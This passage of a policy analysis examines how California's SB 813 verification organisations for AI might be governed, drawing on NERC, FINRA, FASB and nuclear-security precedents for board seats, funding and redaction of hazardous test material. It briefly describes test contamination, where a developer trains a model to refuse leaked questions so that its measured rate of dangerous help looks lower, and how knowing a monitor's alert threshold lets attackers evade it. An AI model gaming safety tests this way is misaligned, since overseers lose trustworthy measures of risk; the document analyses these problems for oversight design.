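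These vetoes favour whatever rule is already in force. If an IVO with FSC-style chambers started with a lenient limit on how much a model may help novices make biological weapons, developers could block any tightening and consumer groups could block any further loosening. A legislature could reverse the existing rule's advantage by making each limit expire after a year unless every chamber renewed it.

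FSC members choose the order of policy motions in a survey that counts each member equally, without the chamber weights. A chamber with more members therefore has more influence over what the assembly discusses first. Motions lapse if the assembly does not reach them.

NERC, which writes electricity reliability standards, wants a process that "no single entity or single interest can dominate". It sorts voters into ten segments. Six are for transmission owners, grid operators, electricity suppliers, utilities that depend on other companies' lines, generators, and traders. The other four are for large customers, small customers, governments and regulators, and the regional bodies that help NERC enforce its standards.

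A NERC standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass, and three-quarters of the voters who signed up must respond. Each segment of voters normally has a weight of one, which NERC divides between "for" and "against" in proportion to its members' votes. If fewer than ten members vote for or against, the segment's weight is only a tenth for each of those votes.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) illustrates the rule with invented turnouts. In one example, only four large customers, five small customers and seven government bodies vote for or against. The weights from these examples show when the six power-industry segments could pass a standard by voting together against everyone else:

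| Turnout | Weight of the six industry segments | Weight of all segments | Industry's share | Can industry pass a standard alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten segments at full weight | 6.0 | 10.0 | 60% | No |
| Few customers and governments vote | 5.8 | 8.2 | 71% | Yes |
| No customers vote | 6.0 | 8.0 | 75% | Yes |

Even at full weight, customers and governments together hold only 30% of the vote, too little to block a standard that everyone else supports. They rarely have full weight. NERC (2025) found in a review of its procedures that the customer segments were chronically short of members and that four of the ten segments had never reached full weight. Membership of the whole voting body fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024.

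A power company can vote once in every segment for which it or its affiliates qualify. Some respondents to a NERC survey complained that this lets large utilities dominate the process. But companies in the industry often disagree with each other, and drafts have repeatedly failed because companies worried about the cost or difficulty of complying.

The review considered replacing the open ballot with a standing body of 22 people, two from each of 11 sectors. Each company would have to choose one sector, and customers would keep their two seats even if few of them took part. But customers would have one of 11 sectors instead of two of ten segments. *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NERC's board accepted final recommendations, including a simpler ballot, in February 2026, and that NERC then consulted on the rule changes.

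A board of public and industry governors votes on FINRA's rules, rather than its member firms. The by-laws require more public governors than industry governors, who hold ten seats. On a board with 11 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive, a rule would need 12 of 22 votes to pass. The public governors could block a rule on their own but would need one more vote to pass one, and the industry governors could do neither on their own.

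### Who picks the members

FINRA's public governors are not allowed to have significant business ties to brokerage firms. But the board appoints them, whereas brokerage firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. An investor who dislikes how a public governor votes cannot vote that person out. The board's public majority is therefore a better answer to the fear of capture than to the charge that voters have no control.

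The 2025 version of SB 813 called its verifiers multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs) but did not reserve board seats for any group. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, each MRO would have audited its own board's composition, its funding and the role of civil society in its work. By January 2026, according to the Senate Rules Committee, a "multistakeholder partnership" was one of four kinds of organisation that could become an independent verification organisation (IVO) under the bill.

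The commission that McNerney proposed in June 2026 did have reserved seats. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis gives both the original appointments and the amendments he accepted in July:

| Seat | Who chose the member in June | Who chose the member after the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or uses AI | Governor | Governor |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or uses AI | Governor | Governor |
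| Academic with experience of AI safety research | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accountancy | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Governor |
| Attorney General, or a designee | Held by virtue of office | Held by virtue of office |

The bill did not include a voting rule. If the commission had used a simple majority, a standard would have needed four votes, so the two business members could not have passed or blocked one by themselves. The governor's five appointees could have passed one without any other votes.

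Because Encode objected, the legislature got two of those appointments. But a separate amendment let the governor choose the accountant, so the governor still appointed a majority of the board. The governor's four appointees (the two business members, the academic and the accountant) could have adopted a standard over the objections of the civil society member, the workers' representative and the Attorney General. Voters could at least have held the governor responsible for that, but they cannot do the same with a private board that appoints its own members.

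The signed Act has no commission and therefore no reserved seats. The agency's working groups must include competing companies' engineers and AI safety experts, but not consumer or labour groups. The text on GovBuddy does not specify how many members each side has, who chooses them or whether they vote.

Requiring boards to include competitors is sensible up to a point, because an engineer from one company can object if another company tries to write its own methods into the state's criteria. But competing companies all benefit from criteria that are cheap to meet. The safety experts may resist such criteria, but they don't represent the workers or consumers who would bear the risk.

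The Act also leaves IVOs free to choose their own boards. It requires independence from "the party being assessed", whereas the 2025 bill required the Attorney General to consider independence from the AI industry as a whole. An IVO whose nine-member board included one executive from each of five developers might argue that none of the five controlled it. The agency could prevent this by adopting designation criteria that bar developers' employees from IVO boards.

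### The industry's complaint of exclusion

Business groups feared in 2025 that industry would have too little involvement in MROs. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about "the exclusion of industry participation in MROs" and warned that MROs would lack knowledge of how requirements work at scale and in different uses. TechNet expected MROs to focus on what companies disclose and overlook internal work, such as testing for risks and building safeguards into particular products.

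The complaint had some basis. The bill did not ban industry members, but it set no threshold for independence from the industry, so an applicant with developers on its board could not have known whether it would qualify.

Developers can share their technical knowledge with a board by answering questions and commenting on drafts, without having a vote. The board does need that knowledge, because it could otherwise write a rule that is impossible to follow or too easy to meet. A developer may know, for example, that a proposed test takes two months to run on a model that it updates every six weeks, or that a safeguard fails in long conversations even though it works in short ones.

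The industry may also have cared less about seats than the complaint suggests. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the removal of the state commission in August 2026, although businesses would have had two guaranteed seats on it. BSA wanted California to rely on international standards bodies instead.

### Why equal seats can carry unequal influence

Participating in standard-setting takes time, and NERC's experience shows that even an industry with thousands of engineers can run short of it. NERC has had trouble finding enough volunteers with the right expertise for some drafting teams, and replacing someone who leaves can take two or three months. Some organisations cannot keep up with the comment periods and ballots, and NERC's review found that some voters reject a standard because they have not read it. A small consumer group would struggle more to keep up, and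 California's Act does not provide for paying members of its working groups.

Board members also need access to the evidence. Under the framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026, evaluators would see a developer's most capable models and an unredacted version of its risk report, and could expect reasonable answers to their questions. That access would go to the evaluating organisation and might not reach every member of its board. A labour representative who had read only a staff summary might then vote on a threshold alongside a developer's employee who had seen the full results for that company's own model. Giving every member the same documents, the same duty of confidentiality and a budget for an independent adviser would narrow the gap.

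Dividing the seats is also complicated because AI safety specialists move between developers and the organisations that evaluate them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Paul Christiano led a safety research team at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Their experience would be useful on a board, and changing jobs does not prove bias. But even if a board reserved three seats for developers and three for safety experts, most of the six members might have worked for the same few companies or hope to. Members could disclose past employers and shareholdings, and agree not to join a developer for a year or two after leaving the board.

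### Client fees, donations and levies

An IVO with a formally independent board still needs its clients' fees to pay its staff. If it has five clients that each pay $1 million a year, a strict threshold that drives one away costs it a fifth of its income, whether consumer representatives or developers hold the majority on its board.

California's Act requires an IVO to describe in its annual report any funding changes that bear on its independence, but does not expressly require it to publish how much each client pays. The May 2025 version of SB 813 would have required the Attorney General to write rules on reporting an MRO's donors, directors and income from certification.

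Philanthropic funding removes the need to please clients. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* states that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers. This policy is a useful safeguard, but it would not exclude a gift from an individual with a large shareholding in an AI company, or audit fees if Fathom became an IVO and charged them. Donors can also withdraw their support, and the public has no say over who they are. Even a non-profit may depend on developers for expensive in-kind support, such as the computing credits that OpenAI gave METR for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

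A compulsory levy deals with more of these problems. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that writes the accounting rules for American companies, once relied on voluntary contributions and sales of its publications. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires companies with publicly traded shares to pay an annual fee to fund it, based largely on their market value. A company that dislikes a new accounting rule still has to pay. FASB's seven members work full time for a salary and must cut ties with their former employers, which also addresses unpaid time and divided loyalty.

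FASB's dispute with companies over stock options suggests that the levy helped. In 1994, while it still depended on voluntary contributions, FASB abandoned a plan to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Companies had lobbied hard against the plan, and the Senate had passed a resolution opposing it. In 2004, by then funded by the levy, FASB adopted the requirement even though the House of Representatives had voted to restrict it. The accounting scandals of the early 2000s had also weakened the companies' case, so the levy doesn't fully explain the different outcome.

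FASB still faced political pressure under the levy. In March 2009 members of a House subcommittee threatened to legislate over rules that made banks report large losses, and FASB relaxed its guidance within three weeks. Critics of private standards want elected politicians to have this kind of control, but here the politicians used it to help the companies that had to follow the standard.

In January 2026 Fathom cited FASB as a successful precedent for IVOs. FASB writes accounting standards but, unlike IVOs, does not audit anyone. Accounting firms do the audits, and a firm cannot attract clients by offering easier accounting rules. FASB is therefore a better precedent for a single body that writes AI standards for every IVO to apply.

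Developers could fund such a body through a levy based on their revenue. If it needed $20 million a year and one company earned half of the industry's revenue, that company would pay $10 million and could not withhold the money because it disliked a threshold. Anthropic's framework also suggests pooled or government funding for evaluators, which would reduce the pressure on their verdicts. The levy would not determine who appoints the body's members. The trustees of FASB's parent foundation choose FASB's members and fill vacancies among the trustees themselves. A legislature that wanted voters to have more control over AI standards could charge developers the levy and let elected officials make the appointments.

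## Open deliberation and hazardous safety information

Elected officials who appointed the members of an AI standards body could judge its work only if they and their voters knew what its standards required and why. But some tests for biological, chemical or cyber risk contain information that would help an attacker, and many tests lose their value once developers have seen the questions. A verifier may therefore have good reasons to keep parts of a standard secret, but it could also cite the same reasons to hide a lenient threshold.

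### How strong the reasons for secrecy are

The strongest reason for keeping a test's content secret is that publishing it could endanger the public. To find out whether a model can help with a dangerous task, testers need the correct answers, which may be as harmful as anything the model could write. Lists of unpatched software flaws or of tricks for getting past a model's safeguards would also be dangerous.

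Verifiers can safely publish the limit on how much risk a model may add, because an attacker gains nothing from knowing that a model must not double novices' success rate at a dangerous task. Publishing the limits built into a safeguard, however, can help an attacker evade it. If monitoring software alerts a developer's staff after 20 suspicious requests in an hour, an attacker who knows the number can avoid the alert by sending only 19.

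Contamination occurs when a model has learned a test's questions during training, so that its score partly reflects memory. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 10% of new requests. If half of the test's questions have leaked and the developer has trained the model to refuse those, the measured rate will be only 5%. Contamination is a strong reason to hide the questions, especially from developers, but it does not justify hiding how many questions there are, which dangers they cover or how many failures are allowed. The need for secrecy also ends when a question is retired, so testers can then publish any that are harmless, as exam boards do with past papers.

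Trade secrets are the weakest reason for hiding a standard, because a standard seldom needs to contain a developer's confidential information. Business groups told California legislators that AI auditors should have a duty to protect such information, which is reasonable for details of how a company built its model. Andrea Martinez, writing for the American University Business Law Review, adds that developers often use other companies' information under non-disclosure agreements, which can conflict with laws that require openness. A verifier may also want to stop rivals from copying an expensive benchmark, but this legitimate business concern hardly outweighs the interest of an injured person whose lawsuit may depend on the standard.

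Some secrets are valuable because the public would object to what they conceal. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee recall that American Airlines' booking software once put the company's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that the company had created the system to gain this advantage.

### What an IVO may redact in California

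According to the text on GovBuddy, California's signed Act lets an IVO redact its annual report when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In any published version, the IVO must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

The IVO sends this report to the agency and the legislature, so a redaction can keep information from the state as well as the public. Suppose an IVO's application set a limit of one harmful reply in ten thousand, and the IVO later changed it to one in a thousand. The agency would have seen the original figure, because the Act does not provide for redactions in applications. The IVO would have to report the change, but it might redact the new figure as a trade secret.

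SB 813's wording closely follows SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 lets a developer redact documents that it "publishes", whereas SB 813 refers to documents that an IVO "provides". The change may have been accidental, but it could leave the agency unable to check the organisations it designates.

SB 813 does not give anyone an express right to see the removed text or challenge a redaction. The agency could create one by requiring IVOs to show its staff the full text as a condition of designation. A member of the public could request the report under the California Public Records Act and sue if the agency withheld it, but the agency could not hand over text it had never received. Someone suing a developer could ask the court to order the IVO to produce the whole standard, probably under a confidentiality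 order. By then the injury would have happened, and the IVO might have destroyed the text after five years.

An IVO might redact what it sends to the state for fear that the state would have to release it. SB 53 exempts certain confidential reports, including those on critical safety incidents, from the Public Records Act. SB 813 has no such exemption, so an IVO that sent the agency dangerous test questions would have to rely on the Act's general exceptions. A specific exemption, combined with a duty to give the agency the full text, would remove most of the case for withholding information from the state.

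### Redactions under SB 53 and the EU code

Under SB 53, large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, with redactions. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But the law does not expressly require them to give the state the unredacted framework. If a developer redacted too much, the Attorney General could sue it for failing to publish what the law requires, but would first have to suspect a problem.

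The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required a developer to keep its unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available. The Attorney General could have demanded to see it.

The EU's code gives government more information than it gives the public. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), commits developers that sign it to giving the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and a report on each model. They may redact a model report only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

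| | SB 813: IVO's annual report | SB 53: developer's published documents | EU code: developer's framework and model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does government get the full text? | The Act does not require it | The Act does not require it | Yes, with a narrow exception for national security law |
| What does the public get? | The Act does not require publication | The framework and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions | Summaries, where necessary for assessing or reducing serious risks |
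| Grounds for removing text from the public version | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| How long must the organisation keep the full text? | Five years | Five years | At least ten years for model documentation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* |

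Illinois's SB 315 also gives public officials more information than it gives the public. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency can read the auditors' reports, while the public gets a high-level summary. California's IVO law is therefore unusual in letting a verifier redact a report it sends to its own supervisor.

### Secret details in nuclear security

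American nuclear regulators have dealt with this conflict for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, defines a "design basis threat", the attack that a plant's private guards must be able to defeat. The public has an interest in knowing how strong that attack is. But if the NRC published the number of attackers that guards must be able to defeat, terrorists could plan an attack with a larger group.

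After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC issued secret orders in 2003 that raised the level of threat nuclear plants must be able to defend against. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and the Californian group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace sued because the NRC had not asked for public comment. The case ended when the NRC agreed to a public rulemaking.

The resulting rule, published in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), requires plants to prepare for several groups attacking from different directions, attackers willing to die, help from insiders, vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyberattacks. The NRC put details such as weapons in separate secret documents, and it also withheld the number of attackers and the size of the bombs from the public.

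People could still comment usefully on the public part of the rule. The NRC received 919 comments, nearly all from individuals. It agreed with a commenter who wanted the rule to cover cyberattacks, although Congress had also told it to consider them. Others complained that the phrase "one or more teams" might let a plant prepare for only one team, and the NRC rewrote it.

Commenters could not tell whether the secret numbers were high enough. Some wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001. The NRC replied that it had analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, but would not reveal the number it had chosen. It could also change the secret documents without a new rulemaking, as long as they stayed within the public rule. Critics called this secret rulemaking. The NRC answered that the documents were guidance and that only the public text was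 legally binding.

The nuclear industry had better access, because its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, saw drafts of the secret documents while the comment period was still open. The states of New Jersey and Illinois also saw them. The NRC said the association had security clearance and needed the documents to help plants prepare. The agency also said it had not considered any private comments on the rule.

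The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already found in *Nuclear Power Plants* that the NRC's staff changed some of their recommendations for the earlier revision after the industry objected to including certain weapons. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO concluded that the process made it appear that the industry's view of what was feasible had shaped how the NRC defined the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), GAO also found the NRC's decisions less transparent because they lacked criteria that others could review.

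GAO found that the number of attackers generally matched the staff's original recommendation, and it did not prove that the industry had weakened the rule. But unlike the public, GAO could compare the recommendations with the final decisions. An AI agency would benefit from a similar reviewer with access to secret material and no stake in the result.

### Public Citizen v. NRC

The 2007 rule did not require plants to defend against attacks by aircraft. About 820 of the comments had asked the NRC to consider shields of steel beams and cables, or something similar. The NRC rejected the idea. It said that stopping aircraft was the job of the military and other federal agencies, and that its own studies showed an air attack was unlikely to both damage a reactor's core and release dangerous radioactivity.

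Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued again. In the Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), all three judges agreed that the NRC had not improperly withheld information. Congress had specifically allowed the NRC to protect nuclear security information, even though agencies must usually publish the facts behind a rule. An AI agency that relied on secret tests would have a stronger legal position if its legislature gave it similar permission.

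The judges disagreed about aircraft. Two thought the NRC had reasonably relied on other agencies and on measures to limit the damage. Judge Sidney Thomas dissented because studies in the public record, some commissioned by the NRC, warned that certain plants might not withstand a commercial jet. The NRC had not explained why its secret studies were better or offered them to the judges for private inspection, so Thomas wrote that the court had to "accept on faith" that they supported the NRC.

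Secrecy can be lawful and sensible, but this is the weakest part of the precedent because a right to sue gives little protection if the judges do not see the evidence either. A law on AI standards could require the agency to show a court, in private, the unredacted version of any material the agency uses to defend a standard.

The nuclear model also needs two changes for AI. First, the NRC had to share some secrets with the industry because guards must know what kind of attack to prepare for, but AI developers should usually be the last to see the exact test questions, since they could train their models to pass the test. Second, the NRC had to hide its threshold, the number of attackers that guards had to prepare for, but most limits on AI risk can be public. People can therefore debate the central value judgement more openly than they could for nuclear plants.

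### Confidential information about the electricity grid

NERC, whose standards need a federal agency's approval, similarly separates public rules from secret details. Anyone can read the physical security standard that followed the Metcalf attack, but not the list of substations it covers. Each owner must protect the information it gives its outside reviewers, for instance with non-disclosure agreements. Evidence of compliance stays on the owner's premises, where inspectors can examine it.

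NERC also has a procedure for writing standards about confidential threats. The people who draft, comment on and vote on such a standard must sign confidentiality agreements, and NERC gives the draft only to companies that would have to follow it. The procedure protects the grid but leaves out the customers who would suffer in a blackout. If an IVO copied it, the IVO would consult developers and exclude everyone else at risk.

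A 2015 federal law on sensitive information about the electric grid offers a better model for challenging redactions. Under that law, the government's decision to protect information expires after five years unless officials renew it, and a federal court can review the decision. SB 813 specifies how long the unredacted text must be kept but sets no deadline for lifting the redactions.

### A tiered scheme

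An agency could use these precedents to decide who may see what. The public would see the outcome, the threshold, the tolerance for error and the reasons for them. Reviewers with security clearance would see the test itself. The agency would choose these reviewers, and some would have to come from outside the AI industry. It would release the remaining material once there was no longer a reason to keep it secret.

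The nuclear industry again provides a precedent for clearing outsiders to see sensitive information. Under rules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised in 2008, the official in charge of a licensing hearing can give an outside party access to protected security information if that person needs it and passes a background check. Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, evaluators would publish their opinion on whether the redactions in a developer's risk report were appropriate. Cleared reviewers could do the same for redactions in an IVO's standard.

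Suppose a standard says that a model may give useful help with no more than 2% of dangerous requests in some hazardous field, and that a model above this limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The test has 1,000 questions, and a model passes if it gives useful help on 12 or fewer. A model exactly at the limit would then pass about 4% of the time, while a model that helps with only 1% of requests would fail about 20% of the time.

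Anyone could debate these figures without seeing any of the test questions. A consumer group might call 2% far too high for such a serious danger. A developer might object that the test fails too many models that are well within the limit, and suggest a longer one.

The reviewers would look for problems that cannot be detected from the published number of questions and pass mark. They might discover that the 1,000 questions are really 100 questions, each reworded ten times. If a model gave the same answer to every version of a question, the test would provide only 100 separate pieces of evidence, and a model at the 2% limit would pass about 40% of the time.

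| Material | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The 2% limit, the tolerance for error and the reasons for both | Everyone | Before the standard takes effect |
| Number of questions, pass mark and general scoring rules | Everyone | Before the standard takes effect |
| Questions and correct answers | The agency and cleared reviewers | Before the standard takes effect; everyone can see harmless questions after the IVO retires them |
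| A model's result | Everyone | When the developer releases the model, or after a repair if the details would help attackers |
| A developer's trade secrets | The agency and those reviewers who need them | Until the protection expires |

Anyone could challenge a redaction, and the agency would have to answer within a fixed time. If the challenger was not satisfied, a judge could read the passage in private. Every redaction would lapse on a set date unless the agency renewed it. The agency could renew redactions of dangerous biological information indefinitely, but it would rarely be justified in doing so for a software flaw that had been fixed.

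California's agency could require much of this through its criteria for IVOs. It would probably need a new law for the exemption from the Public Records Act and for appeals to a judge.

Some value judgements would remain hidden, such as whether a vague or partly correct answer counts as "useful help". A lenient scorer could turn a failure into a pass. Published scoring rules with harmless examples would reduce scorers' discretion, but the hardest cases might be too dangerous to publish. Outsiders also could not tell whether the secret questions resembled what real attackers would ask.

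The public would have to trust the reviewers on both points. There may be few qualified people without ties to developers. A government could also refuse clearance to its strongest critics. The government could reduce these risks by letting consumer and labour groups nominate some reviewers and by giving refused candidates a right of appeal. The reviewers should also publish how many of them disagreed with a decision, even when they cannot safely explain why.
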